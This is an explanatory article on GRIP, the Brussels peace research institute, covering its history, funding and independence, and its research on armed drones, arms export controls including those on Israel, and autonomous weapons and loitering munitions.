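# GRIP, the Brussels peace research institute, on drones and autonomous weapons

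## What GRIP is, who runs it and who pays for it

The Groupe de recherche et d'information sur la paix et la sécurité (GRIP) is a French-language research institute in Brussels, founded by Bernard Adam in 1979. Its staff study armed conflicts, defence policy and the production, trade and control of weapons, and write for the general public, ministries and parliaments. They now also study armed drones and weapons that choose their own targets. Since October 2020, GRIP has belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

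GRIP calls itself independent. It also has a declared political outlook and gets nearly all of its money from public bodies, including two defence ministries and a regional government that owns an arms manufacturer.

### History and leadership

In 1979 the Soviet Union was deploying SS-20 nuclear missiles within range of Western Europe. In response, NATO ministers meeting in Brussels on 12 December decided to station new American missiles in Europe and at the same time offer Moscow talks on limiting them. The communiqué on this "double-track" decision is among the documents in CVCE's *The Euromissile crisis*. Belgium, which was to host some of the missiles, already had an organised peace movement. Galand (1984), in *Le CNAPD*, describes how that coalition of Belgian peace groups opened a debate in 1977 under the slogan "disarm to develop". The debate soon focused mainly on the missiles.

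Adam came from the same circles. According to GRIP's *Curriculum vitae de Bernard Adam* (2020), he had been national secretary of the Christian Movement for Peace and had then done 22 months of civilian service there as a conscientious objector. He graduated in economics in 1978 and continued teaching in secondary schools until 1990, eleven years into his time as director. The institute's early work included *Le dossier des euro-missiles* (1981), a 278-page file on the missiles by Adam, Zaks and De Muelenaere.

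In 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, named GRIP a "Messenger of Peace" for its contribution to peace (GRIP, 2020). The Cold War, GRIP's original subject, was over by then, and its researchers moved on to small arms, controls on arms transfers, conflicts in Africa and European defence.

Adam stayed for 31 years. GRIP (2010) announced that he would step down on 1 May 2010 and become president of the board, with his deputy Xavier Zeebroek, a specialist in African conflicts and peacekeeping, succeeding him. Luc Mampaey, an economist of the arms industry, took over in May 2012. According to GRIP's *Mampaey Luc*, he had begun his career with eight years as a non-commissioned officer in the Belgian forces, followed by ten at an aerospace company.

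Yannick Quéau has been director since 2020. Agatha Verdebout is his deputy and Professor Michel Liégeois chairs the board, according to GRIP's *Rapport annuel 2025*. Quéau was still director on 30 June 2026, when GRIP republished a magazine interview with him. That year's changes were in communications, where Laura Dubois, a former journalist, took charge and a new logo replaced the one GRIP had used for 45 years.

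### Staff, publications and editorial line

GRIP had 15 staff in 2025, ten of them researchers, counting the director and his deputy. Thirty-three associate researchers in Belgium, France and Africa also contributed texts. The institute has shrunk since 2010, when it had about twenty staff, including twelve researchers.

The institute publishes in three formats. Reports are the longest and present its main research. Analysis notes are ten to twenty pages long and explain the background and stakes of one question. *Éclairages* (roughly, "spotlights") explain a topical matter to non-specialists in a few pages. In 2025 GRIP counted 47 publications: 5 reports, 21 notes and 21 *éclairages*. This total is slightly inflated because it includes a translation of data from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and counts the French and English versions of one text separately. GRIP's audience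 is harder to gauge because the annual reports for 2021, 2023 and 2025 all give the same figure of 67,000 website visits.

In the editorial line it revised in 2025, GRIP says openly that it promotes peace, the peaceful settlement of disputes and human security, meaning the safety of people as distinct from that of states. It criticises "militarist" arguments, by which it means those that give priority to military means in answering threats to peace. It also promises rigorous and nuanced research and says it is not naive about actors inclined to use violence.

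None of this is strict pacifism. In *L'Europe connait-elle une frénésie militariste ?*, an interview with Papy (2026), Quéau supported military spending to help Ukraine and listed what European armies lack, including missile defences, early-warning systems and Ukrainian-style drones. He also said that politicians exaggerate the Russian threat and use it to justify cuts elsewhere. GRIP's authors are likely to start out sceptical of rearmament, so it helps to check whether the evidence in a given text supports their scepticism.

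### The accounts for 2025

GRIP's operating income in 2025 was €1,243,418, including €666,854 from subsidies, €386,416 from contracts and €21,088 from donations. Subsidies were therefore 54% of the total, but they are shown as 66% in the annual report's income chart. The 66% figure is correct if it includes €154,713 in reductions of employers' social-security contributions, which the accounts list separately. These reductions are also public support, so 66% is the better measure of GRIP's dependence on the state.

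The table breaks the income down by payer. The sums for individual funders follow from the percentages in GRIP's charts and are approximate.

| Payer | What the money is for | Amount in 2025 | Share of operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actiris, the Brussels employment office | Subsidised jobs | €293,000 | 24% |
| Fédération Wallonie-Bruxelles, the government of Belgium's French-speaking community | Adult education | €280,000 | 23% |
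| Belgian social security | Reduced employers' contributions | €155,000 | 12% |
| Walloon Region | Contract: monitoring of arms production and transfers | €150,000 | 12% |
| French Ministry of the Armed Forces | Contract: research on peacekeeping | €124,000 | 10% |
| Two smaller employment schemes | Subsidised jobs | €93,000 | 8% |
| Organisation internationale de la Francophonie (OIF), the body of French-speaking states | Contracts: peacekeeping, disinformation | €63,000 | 5% |
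| Swiss defence department | Contract: research on peacekeeping | €50,000 | 4% |
| Private donors | General support | €21,000 | 2% |
| Other | Sales, membership fees and sundries | €14,000 | 1% |

Most of the subsidies pay for staff posts, and wages, at €984,732, make up almost four fifths of GRIP's spending. In return for adult-education funding and official recognition, GRIP has to publish about twenty analyses and two longer studies a year for the general public.

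GRIP's finances are sound again after a crisis that nearly closed the institute. Contract income halved from €592,176 in 2019 to €296,934 in 2020, when GRIP also had exceptional charges of about €166,000 and ended the year with a loss of €304,506. Together with a small earlier deficit, this left a loss of about €315,100 carried forward in the 2021 accounts. Nine employees left in 2021 through retirement or redundancy, according to GRIP's annual report for that year, and three researchers joined. GRIP ran a surplus every year from 2021 to 2025, with €149,672 in 2021 and €27,827 in 2025. The balance carried forward turned positive in the 2024 accounts and reached €36,366 in the 2025 accounts, while short-term debts fell from €512,574 in 2020 to €180,030 in 2025. Much of the recovery came from lower spending, and contract income in 2025 was still a third below its 2019 level.

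### How independent is it?

At GRIP's fortieth anniversary, Mampaey called it the only defence research centre that could claim to be independent, according to the newspaper article *Issu du pacifisme, le Grip a 40 ans* (2019). Testing that comparison would require the accounts of every rival. GRIP itself argues more modestly that it is independent because it has several funders, none of them dominant. The 2025 figures support this description of its funding, since no funder supplied as much as a quarter of the income.

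Almost all of these funders, however, are public bodies. Subsidies, contracts and social-security reductions made up 97% of operating income. Sales of publications fell from €31,279 in 2018 to €80 in 2025. GRIP argued in 2020 that greater support from the public in particular would guarantee its freedom, but donations still make up 2% of the budget, as they did then. GRIP also ran short of contracts in 2020.

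The French and Swiss defence ministries look like GRIP's most awkward funders. Together they supplied about €174,000, which was 45% of contract income and 14% of all operating income. Their money goes to the Observatoire Boutros-Ghali, a programme of French-language research on UN peacekeeping that GRIP has run since 2016. GRIP names the French ministry as the Observatory's founding partner. The Swiss ministry's link to the programme is an inference. GRIP lists the "Swiss Confederation" among the Observatory's backers, and the defence department is the only Swiss body in its chart of contracts.

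Six of GRIP's 47 publications in 2025 came out under the Observatory's name. They covered topics such as the environmental footprint of peacekeeping missions, the forced withdrawal of UN troops from Mali and the mental health of soldiers on mission. Liégeois, the board's president, wrote one of the six. None was about drones or autonomous weapons, so the two ministries do not commission the work examined in the following sections, although any contract that contributes to GRIP's overheads supports all its work. France is also one of the world's largest arms exporters and so a natural subject for GRIP. In 2023 GRIP published a critical note on France's position in Libya, and in 2025 it published another on the massacre of Thiaroye, where French colonial troops shot West African soldiers in 1944. The second note appeared under the adult-education programme, outside the Observatory.

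Wallonia is the harder case, because its government both funds GRIP and is a subject of its research. The Walloon Region, the government of Belgium's French-speaking south, pays for the *Cellule de veille*, GRIP's monitoring unit on arms production and transfers. According to GRIP's annual report for 2023, the unit informs the authorities and the public, keeps databases on arms embargoes and the Belgian arms industry, and follows security in about ten countries for the Region. It produced 11 of GRIP's 47 publications in 2025. The Region has also decided on arms export licences since Belgium transferred that power to its regions in 2003. It is the sole owner of FN Herstal, the firearms maker near Liège, so it can profit from exports it licenses.

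This arrangement does not seem to have silenced GRIP, which has often published criticism of Walloon arms exports. In 2003 Adam attacked the transfer of licensing to the regions as "anachronistic and dangerous" in the newspaper *Le Soir*. In 2009, after Belgium's highest administrative court had suspended licences for an FN contract with Libya, he told *La Libre Belgique* that he would have signed the same ruling. GRIP lists both pieces among his writings. Mampaey wrote a report on the company itself, *Groupe Herstal S.A. L'heure des decisions* (2000). In 2021, when the Region was already one of its funders, GRIP published an analysis of the "blind spots" in Walloon export controls and monitored Walloon arms sales to countries fighting in Yemen for an Amnesty International project. Two of the *Cellule de veille*'s notes in 2025, both by Samuel Longuet, concerned the legal obligation to suspend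 arms exports to Israel, a delicate question that any licensing authority has to face.

This is good evidence that Walloon funding does not determine what GRIP's authors may publish. It is weaker evidence about whether the funding affects their choice of subjects, because there would be no record of a topic that nobody proposed. It also doesn't cover GRIP's unpublished expert work, which the annual reports for 2021 and 2023 mention in passing.

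GRIP's statement of principles, *Fundamental options* (2009), declares the institute independent of any public or private organisation and sets the same aim for its funding. It has no rule on whether a funder may see or amend a draft. In practice, GRIP's openness is a stronger safeguard. The institute publishes its accounts, and its list of publications for 2025 gives the programme behind each text. For example, an article on Israeli targeting in Gaza is listed under the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The interview with Papy carries a notice that the opinions in it do not necessarily reflect the position of GRIP as a whole. Such a notice lets authors depart from an institutional position, and it means that an argument should be attributed to the person who signed it before it is attributed to GRIP.

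### The weapons and the law

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. A remote operator normally flies it, watches the target through its cameras and decides when to fire, and the aircraft then returns to base. A loitering munition circles an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives and destroys itself in the strike, which is why newspapers and some of GRIP's titles call it a "kamikaze drone".

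Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on how it comes to strike, whatever its shape. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors compare what they detect with a general profile of a target, and a match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots". The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it already covers some ships' guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves.

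A weapon's critical functions are selecting a target and attacking it. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands on its own is not an autonomous weapon if a person still selects the target and carries out the attack. Some loitering munitions can work either way, depending on whether the operator has to approve the strike.

Campaigners want to make meaningful human control a legal standard. It requires a person to understand the weapon, be able to foresee its effects where it will be used, and be accountable for its use. States have not agreed on a legal definition. Someone who only presses a button when a screen prompts them to might not meet the standard.

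The main forum for these questions has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its member states took up the issue of autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2013 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts on it in 2016. The member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

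## Armed drones and arms transfers in GRIP's work

In February 2011, the press was reporting almost daily that American drones had killed insurgents in northern Pakistan. In *Drones*, a short text for GRIP, Mekdour (2011) described the aircraft as a commercial success and a weapon of doubtful legality, since inaccurate CIA strikes were also killing civilians. He also saw peaceful uses, such as preventing forest fires and helping rescuers after disasters.

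### The EU and armed drones

In *Utilisation des drones armés par des États de l'UE*, Jomier (2021) asked whether the European Union had restrained the spread of armed drones or contributed to it. She focused on MALE ("medium altitude, long endurance") drones, large aircraft that can watch an area for many hours. In May 2021 France already had armed Reapers, an American model. Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Belgium had bought unarmed drones to which they could later add missiles or bombs. Germany was leasing Heron TP drones from Israel and could not decide whether to arm them. A parliamentary debate planned for December 2020 did not take place because the Social Democrats unexpectedly backed out.

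The European Parliament had called for a common policy in resolutions of 2014 and 2016, and in 2017 it asked for uncrewed systems to appear explicitly on the EU's list of controlled military goods. Jomier found that nothing came of these appeals. EU military missions borrow their equipment from member states, so a mission could use armed drones even though the EU had no doctrine for them and no clear rule on who would be responsible for a strike. In 2019 the EU announced €100 million for the Eurodrone, a MALE drone able to fire missiles. Airbus expected to sell 60 to Germany, Italy, France and Spain, with the first deliveries around 2028.

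Jomier concluded that the member states had presented the EU with a fait accompli. Each had bought drones for its own reasons, and the EU then adapted to their choices and began to pay for the next model. She inferred the EU's support for armed drones from its actions, since no EU body ever announced such a policy.

She thinks this left out several questions. One is whether drones make force too easy to use. Jomier takes this argument from Micah Zenko and Sarah Kreps of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A government that risks no pilot may strike sooner, kill a suspect it could have captured, or shoot down a neighbour's drone where it would have spared a crewed jet. Another question is the legality of strikes abroad, which must comply with the laws of war, human rights law and the rules on using force on another state's territory. Lawyers disagree about how to classify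 a strike on an armed group in a country that has not consented to it.

Jomier's remaining questions concern accountability. Amnesty International counted at least 14 civilians killed and 8 injured in American drone strikes in Somalia in 2017 and 2018, although the US military had reported no civilian harm. Several EU states gave the American targeted killing programme data or access to bases, and she asks, without answering, whether that could make the EU complicit.

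There is a good case against Jomier's view. Drones meet a real military need, as she accepted in a later interview, APA News' *Les risques liés à l'usage abusif des drones armés*. They are harder to spot than fighter jets, can stay in the air longer and put no pilot in danger. Existing law also covers them, although Jomier writes of a "legal void". The rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on proportionate force apply to every air strike, and her hard case would be just as hard if a piloted jet dropped the bomb. Defence also remains a national power, so the EU could not have stopped France from buying Reapers, as Jomier says.

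These objections weaken the legal part of her argument most. Her evidence of civilian harm also comes mainly from American strikes, so it shows what armed drones can lead to but is weak evidence of how European forces use them. Her argument about money is stronger. The EU itself chose to award the Eurodrone grant, and did so before its governments had agreed on when such a drone may be used. "Without a debate" is too strong, given the Parliament's resolutions, but it is fair to say the debate had no effect on the spending.

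GRIP also had its own position in this dispute as a member of the European Forum on Armed Drones, a network of NGOs that monitors these weapons and campaigns for transparency. Jomier discloses this membership when she cites the network's views.

#### Belgium's MQ-9B drones

Belgium chose the MQ-9B, a newer relative of the Reaper, and bought it without weapons. The purchase shows how a fait accompli can come about in two steps. A government first buys a surveillance aircraft, which few people oppose. Arming it later is a much smaller decision, because the state already owns the aircraft and has trained the crews. Supporters of arming can reply that each step still needs a political decision, and that troops may have to wait for a jet if the drone that finds an attacker cannot fire.

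This reasoning extends Jomier's argument to Belgium, which she barely discusses. She names it among the countries whose drones could carry weapons later, but does not describe the Belgian dispute over arming them. Her note covers what was at stake in 2021, but not what Belgian governments have decided since.

#### What has changed since 2021

The EU has become much more involved in arming its members. It has had a defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, since December 2024, and GRIP published a note on the limits of his mandate in 2025. In May 2025 EU governments created SAFE, which offers up to €150 billion in loans for arms purchases, which can include drones. This is far more than the sums that Jomier worried about in 2021. European armies have also started to buy a different, much cheaper kind of drone that they expect to lose.

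### Are kamikaze drones revolutionary?

*Les drones kamikazes* (Küntzler 2025) examines whether drones and loitering munitions are a true revolution in warfare, as General Carsten Breuer, Germany's top military officer, called them. The German army announced its first purchase of loitering munitions in April 2025, and Austria followed in May. In October, the German company Rheinmetall began making them in Sardinia with the Israeli company UVision to fill an order worth more than €200 million for eight European countries.

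Küntzler begins by defining a "kamikaze drone" as any drone that carries a built-in explosive and blows up on impact, so loitering munitions are only one type. The Iranian-designed Shahed 136, which Russia uses in large numbers against Ukraine, normally flies straight to coordinates chosen before launch, though many writers call it a loitering munition too. Küntzler doubts that one verdict can cover all these weapons, because they differ widely in size and flight time. Some fit in a soldier's backpack and fly for about twenty minutes, while others weigh over a hundred kilograms or stay up for more than eleven hours.

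The case that drones have revolutionised warfare rests on their low price and large numbers. Küntzler cites a March 2025 estimate that cheap drones carried out more than 95% of the long-range strikes in the war in Ukraine. A Shahed costs about $40,000, and shooting one down often costs more. Ukrainian planners found that a large enough wave of drones could use up Russian air defences and clear the way for heavier weapons. In *Design, Destroy, Dominate* (2025), a paper for the French institute Ifri, Touret went further and argued that mass drone use in Ukraine seems to meet the conditions of a genuine military revolution.

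Küntzler then describes the drones' failures. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London found that 60 to 80% of small drones at the Ukrainian front never reached their targets, and that most hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy them. Rain, wind and fog disrupt the sensors. Many of the tanks in online videos had hit a mine or broken down before the drone arrived. Drones caused a large share of Russian losses, which the same researchers attributed partly to Ukraine's shortage of artillery.

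Long-range drones also have drawbacks. Ukraine intercepted 80% of incoming drones in October 2025, compared with roughly 75% of cruise missiles and 15% of ballistic missiles. A Shahed drone carries 50 kg of explosive, while an Iskander ballistic missile carries 480 to 700 kg. Küntzler cites an American study which found that ballistic missiles and some cruise missiles cost Russia less than drones per kilogram of explosive delivered.

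That result depends heavily on what one measures. On Küntzler's figures, if every drone that escapes interception hits its target, each Shahed launched delivers an average of 10 kg, at about $4,000 per kilogram. An Iskander delivers about 410 to 600 kg on average, so it is cheaper per kilogram only if it costs less than roughly $1.6 million to $2.4 million. However, Russia would spend about $200,000 on Shaheds per hit, which is a low price if the target is a transformer that 50 kg can wreck. Even the drones that Ukraine shoots down have some value to Russia, because they use up Ukrainian ammunition.

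Küntzler concludes that kamikaze drones have clear advantages in Ukraine, but that these come more from low cost and mass use, often alongside other weapons, than from the technology itself. She expects the balance to shift as defences improve. She is also cautious about AI-guided swarms, since most kamikaze drones in Ukraine still had a human pilot or flew to preset coordinates.

Küntzler's disagreement with Touret is limited. He writes about drones of every kind, including reusable ones, and about the small workshops that build and adapt them. By Küntzler's account, he also rejects the idea of a "miracle weapon". An army could be going through the change he describes even if most of its drones miss. Küntzler's evidence is a good reason for European governments not to replace artillery with kamikaze drones, but it does not settle whether drones as a whole are changing how armies fight.

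#### The Mexican cartels

Jomier warned in 2021 that armed groups would get hold of these weapons, citing the explosive drones that Yemen's Houthi movement sent into Saudi Arabia. GRIP returned to this danger in a December 2025 note by Georges Berghezan, *Le drone, pièce maîtresse de l'arsenal des narcos mexicains* ("The drone, centrepiece of the Mexican drug cartels' arsenal").

Other research supports the view that drones matter to the cartels. Håvard Haugstvedt studied 44 documented incidents between 2017 and 2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026). The Jalisco New Generation Cartel carried out 18 attacks and La Familia Michoacana 14. Haugstvedt compares the pattern to small strategic bombing campaigns meant to coerce. Semafor's *Mexican cartels ramp up use of drones* (2025) reported that some cartels have sent members to Ukraine to train as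 drone operators. Criminal groups also use drones to deliver contraband, according to Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future*.

Forty-four incidents in eight years is probably an undercount, since many attacks in remote villages go unrecorded. The figure does not show that drones matter more to the cartels than guns, and Berghezan had published a GRIP report that March on gun trafficking from the United States to Mexico. Cheap civilian drones are hard to regulate through arms control because anyone can buy one and add explosives later. Export rules work better on military drones and their parts.

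### Which export rules apply to drones

Jomier lists three international agreements that can apply to armed drones: the Arms Trade Treaty, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Belgium takes part in all three. EU states must also follow a 2008 Common Position on military exports, and the EU's military list includes uncrewed aircraft designed for military use.

| Rule | Legal force | What it requires |
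|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Binding on its parties (116 in July 2025) | A national licensing system, and refusal where there is an overriding risk of serious violations |
| EU Common Position, 2008 | Binding on EU states | A case-by-case assessment against eight criteria |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Political commitment | A strong presumption of refusal for drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km |
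| Wassenaar Arrangement | Political commitment | National controls on shared lists of arms and dual-use goods |

*Avis sur les transferts d’armes* (2025), an opinion by France's national human rights commission (CNCDH), summarises the treaty's two main tests. Article 6 bans some transfers outright, including those that would breach a UN embargo or serve genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess the risks of any other export before licensing it. Both articles cover parts and components as well as complete weapons.

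Jomier argues that these agreements leave gaps because they long predate armed drones. That cannot be right for the Arms Trade Treaty, which is two years newer than Mekdour's text on drones. Her point about the lack of specific rules is stronger. All EU states except France, Croatia and Cyprus joined talks in 2016 on international standards for exporting and using armed drones, but the talks had produced nothing by 2021.

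A Flemish case shows how a drone part can escape export controls. Longuet (2025), in *De l’obligation de suspendre les exportations d’armes vers Israël*, describes how ScioTeq supplied screens to Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms maker, for the ground stations that control its Hermes 450 and 900 drones. Elbit sold the drones to the Israeli army, although Flanders was supposed to have ended arms deliveries to that army in 2006. Jan Jambon, then head of the Flemish government, told parliament in March 2023 that the screens were "generic products" and needed no licence. The Flemish peace group Vredesactie found that ScioTeq had requested and received licences for the screens when Elbit's customer was not the Israeli army.

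On 1 April 2024, Israeli forces used a Hermes 450 to bomb an aid convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, killing seven people. Longuet does not show that Flemish screens were used to control that drone. The licensing problem exists either way, because the same product was treated as military for some buyers and generic for another.

### The two databases

GRIP's *Cellule de veille* has two public databases that help with this kind of research. The first, among the most visited parts of GRIP's website, lists the owners, finances, economic indicators and activities of each Belgian arms company. A reader could use it to find out, for example, which Belgian suppliers have foreign arms companies as shareholders.

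The second database lists the arms embargoes that international and regional organisations have imposed since 2000. For each one, it records which weapons and people the embargo covers, how it has changed, and whether it applies to imports, exports, brokering or financing. Neither database records individual export licences, so researchers still have to look for those in parliamentary answers, government reports and the press. The embargo database is also of limited help where states disagree about whether they have to stop exports without a formal embargo, as they did over Israel in 2025.

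### The duty to stop arms exports to Israel

Longuet wrote three notes on Israel for the *Cellule de veille* in 2025. The first, *Comment qualifier les violations du droit international par Israël en Palestine ?*, sets out the violations of international law in Gaza and the West Bank, using reports by UN bodies, human rights groups, independent experts and investigative journalists, some of them Israeli. The second, *Sources et portée de l’obligation de suspendre les exportations d’armes vers Israël*, argues that these violations oblige other states to stop almost all arms exports to Israel.

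He finds three sources for this duty.

- The Geneva Conventions require states to "ensure respect" for the laws of war, including by other states. The Common Position therefore tells EU governments to refuse an export if there is a "clear risk" that it will serve serious violations.
- The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent genocide. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that this duty begins once a state knows, or should know, of a serious risk. In January 2024 the Court found a "real and imminent risk" of irreparable harm to the right of Palestinians in Gaza to protection from genocide.
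- States must not help to maintain an unlawful occupation. In July 2024 the Court advised, by twelve votes to three, that this applies to Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory.

Longuet reads the resulting ban very broadly, as covering body armour and training equipment as well as bombs, and even missile defences if Israel placed them to protect land it had annexed. He rejects any general exception for Israel's security.

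The argument is strongest for weapons and parts that Israel could use in Gaza, where UN bodies had repeatedly reported violations. The case for a near-total embargo is easier to challenge. Longuet relies on the French text of Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids a transfer if the state knows that the arms "could" serve to commit the listed crimes. The equally authentic English text has "would be used", which is harder to prove. He also argues that the sixth criterion of the Common Position, on the buyer's respect for international law, implies a total embargo, but it only obliges governments to take the buyer's record into account.

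In April 2024 the Court declined to order Germany to stop its exports in a case brought by Nicaragua, though it reminded all states of their duties on arms transfers. The French government took a narrower position than Longuet. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, it said that France delivers no weapons to Israel but allows components for defensive systems or for re-export to other countries.

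#### What European states did

In September 2025 Longuet compared the conduct of four governments with this duty. Belgium's federal and regional authorities had agreed in 2009 to stop arming the parties to the fighting in Gaza, but still allowed exports to Israeli companies that would send the finished goods elsewhere. The Walloon company PB Clermont, for example, supplied powder to an Israeli ammunition maker on those terms. In February 2024 Wallonia suspended its remaining licences, citing the Court's January order. Flanders granted 17 licences for exports to Israel between October 2023 and the end of 2024, mostly for optical and imaging equipment that was due to leave Israel again.

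The Walloon decree also left a gap in transit controls. It only covered cargo that workers moved from one vehicle or aircraft to another, so it did not apply to munitions bound for Israel that stayed on board during stops at Liège airport. Wallonia banned all such transit through its airports in May 2024. A year later Belgium's highest administrative court annulled the ban because the government had not asked for the court's opinion first, and the new Walloon government had no plans to replace the ban. In July 2025 a Brussels court ordered Flanders to block the transit of military goods to Israel unless there were guarantees of civilian use, and Flanders appealed. By August the federal government was working on a decree to close Belgian airspace to arms for Israel.

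The other three governments also left themselves room to keep exporting. In February 2024, a Dutch court forced the Netherlands to end some exports, but the government read the ruling as allowing others. The country hosts a warehouse that supplies F-35 fighter jet parts across Europe and to Israel. Britain restricted its exports in September 2024 without banning them all. Italy announced a suspension in November 2023, which Longuet considers misleading.

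His Belgian evidence is detailed and easy to check, since much of it comes from parliamentary records. It also relies a good deal on journalists' investigations and on Vredesactie, which campaigns against the arms trade. Some claims are still unproven. For example, Vredesactie believes that parcels FedEx moved through Liège contained F-35 parts. Prosecutors had opened an investigation but had not yet established what was inside.

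In October, Longuet (2025) followed the notes with an interview of four law professors from the Université libre de Bruxelles about the war and other states' duties. Longuet cites a long article that one of them, Anne Lagerwall, had written on the same duty to block arms transfers. Lagerwall sits on GRIP's board, so her agreement is not fully independent support for GRIP's work.

*Les exportations d’armes de l’Allemagne* (Küntzler and Longuet, 2026), which GRIP published in April 2026, examines the "contradictions and ambiguities" of an export policy that Germany describes as restrictive and responsible. Germany had announced no special measures on exports to Israel when Longuet wrote his July note.

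## GRIP's inquiry into autonomous weapons and AI targeting

GRIP was already writing about "killer robots" in 2017, but its main inquiry came in 2021, a few months after it joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Stan Brabant, then GRIP's deputy director, carried it out. He had worked for the charity Handicap International and had initiated Belgium's ban on cluster munitions. Both of his 2021 publications call for a treaty, so he was investigating weapons he already wanted states to ban or restrict.

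### Six arms makers and two answers

For his note *Robots tueurs* (29 March 2021), Brabant collected what arms makers and the specialist press had published about new weapons, mostly loitering munitions. He focused on these munitions because the Stockholm institute SIPRI had found in 2017 that they were the only offensive weapons known to be able to find and attack targets by themselves. He then wrote to six firms to ask how much control a person kept over the weapons.

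| Firm | Weapon | What the firm had published | Answer by November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM, Turkey | Kargu and Kargu-2, small quadcopters | "Autonomous and manual" modes | None to GRIP, but public statements |
| Israel Aerospace Industries | Mini Harpy | A fully autonomous mode and an operator mode, with control "until the last moment" | None |
| Zala Aero, Russia | Lancet | Finds and hits a target autonomously | None |
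| Pride Systems, Armenia | Two 5 kg drones | The drone picks a target itself if it loses contact with its operator | None |
| Edge Group, United Arab Emirates | QX series | AI algorithms aim the weapon; nothing on the operator's role | Yes |
| Ziyan UAV, China | Blowfish A3, an armed helicopter drone | Carries out precision strikes autonomously | None |

No firm had replied when the note came out. Brabant warned that makers advertise their products while protecting their know-how, and that he could hardly judge how reliable their information was. He still concluded that human control over the critical functions was "very clearly" disappearing, and named the weapons of all six firms as examples. This went further than his evidence on the QX, since he had noted that Edge did not specify whether a person could operate it.

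Edge replied to him the same day, and Brabant (2021) quotes the reply in *Robots tueurs*, the longer report he published in November under the same main title. According to Edge, the munition flies close to the target, and the operator uses the on-board camera to decide whether it is the right one. The operator then confirms the target and starts the video tracking, and software follows the target as its image changes in shape, size and position. The operator can abort at any time, for example if the target looks different from closer up.

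According to this account, a person selects the target and the software only keeps the weapon pointed at it, so a QX used this way is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition. But the evidence is an email from Edge's communications department, and Edge also wrote that it had all the technology to make the QX fully autonomous. Human control therefore depends on how people choose to set up and use the weapon, which an outsider cannot check by looking at the hardware.

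STM never answered GRIP directly. In June 2021 its chief executive said that the Kargu-2 could not choose a target and attack unless the operator pressed a button, and that the operator could cancel the attack until the moment of impact. Edge's account is much the same. Brabant contrasted the chief executive's statement with STM's publicity, which had described the Kargu as able to "act autonomously, learn and make decisions". He also worried about its facial recognition, which suggested a weapon for hunting people, and about STM's plans to fly it in swarms.

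A similar contradiction involves the Mission Master, a German robot vehicle. Its maker, Rheinmetall, promises that a machine will never decide when to open fire. Yet the vehicle can launch the Warmate, a Polish munition whose maker advertised it as able to destroy targets "without human intervention". Both statements can be true if the Warmate has one mode that requires a human decision and another that does not. Brabant's comparisons are good evidence that these firms' assurances do not settle whether a human will always decide when to fire, though a sales video is not a reliable guide to what a weapon can do in war.

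The November report came out under the *Cellule de veille*, which the Walloon Region funds, but Brabant still included a case involving the Region's own arms maker, FN. He cited a *New York Times* investigation according to which Israel's Mossad killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 with an FN MAG machine gun on a robotic mount. The newspaper called the weapon "remote-control" and "A.I.-assisted", so the case is an example of automated aiming and does not show that a machine chose the target.

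### Three reported first uses

In the same report, Brabant wrote that autonomous weapons had been used in at least three recent conflicts. To establish this, he needed to show that the weapons could select and attack targets by themselves and that soldiers had used them that way. His evidence for the first point is much better than for the second.

In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan used four types of Israeli loitering munition in Nagorno-Karabakh. SIPRI had found that two of them, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K, had a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defences. Both could also work with a human operator, and the Harop's maker said it had a "man in the loop". A third, the SkyStriker, was "fully autonomous" according to its maker, Elbit, but struck targets "designated by the operator". Brabant gives no evidence of which mode Azerbaijani troops used in any strike.

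Libya is the best-known case. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones and loitering munitions had pursued retreating forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The panel classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. The press took little notice until May, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an article on whether a "flying killer robot" had been used.

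The panel's description conflicts with STM's, because an operator who has no link to the munition cannot watch its camera or call off the attack. However, a weapon that does not need a link may still have one. A munition may also fly the last stretch alone towards a target that a person picked before launch, as many guided missiles do. In the passage that Brabant quotes, the panel attributes the attacks to both remotely flown combat drones and autonomous weapons, and describes no strike in which a munition chose its own target. The panel's findings on the arms embargo, which it was assigned to monitor, are firmer. It reported that the Kargu-2, the Warmate and the Israeli Harpy had all reached Libya in breach of the embargo, and that the Kargu-2 had come from Turkey.

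The third case is the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, when an Israeli unit used a swarm of Elbit drones to find and strike Palestinians who were firing rockets. Brabant admits that neither the type of drone nor the degree of human control was known, yet earlier in the report he describes the episode as the use of "a first swarm of autonomous weapons". The unit also had separate precision weapons, so the drones may have located targets for someone else to hit.

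All three wars involved weapons that could probably act autonomously or that worked together in new ways, but Brabant does not prove that a machine chose its own target in any of them. Such proof would be hard to get, because a wreck does not readily show which mode the weapon was in, and the army that has the records has little reason to publish them.

### Do swarms escape human control?

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate to act as a single unit. India demonstrated a 75-drone swarm in January 2021, and *Forbes* reported that the US Navy was working on "super swarms" of up to a million. Brabant found these more alarming than anything else in his report.

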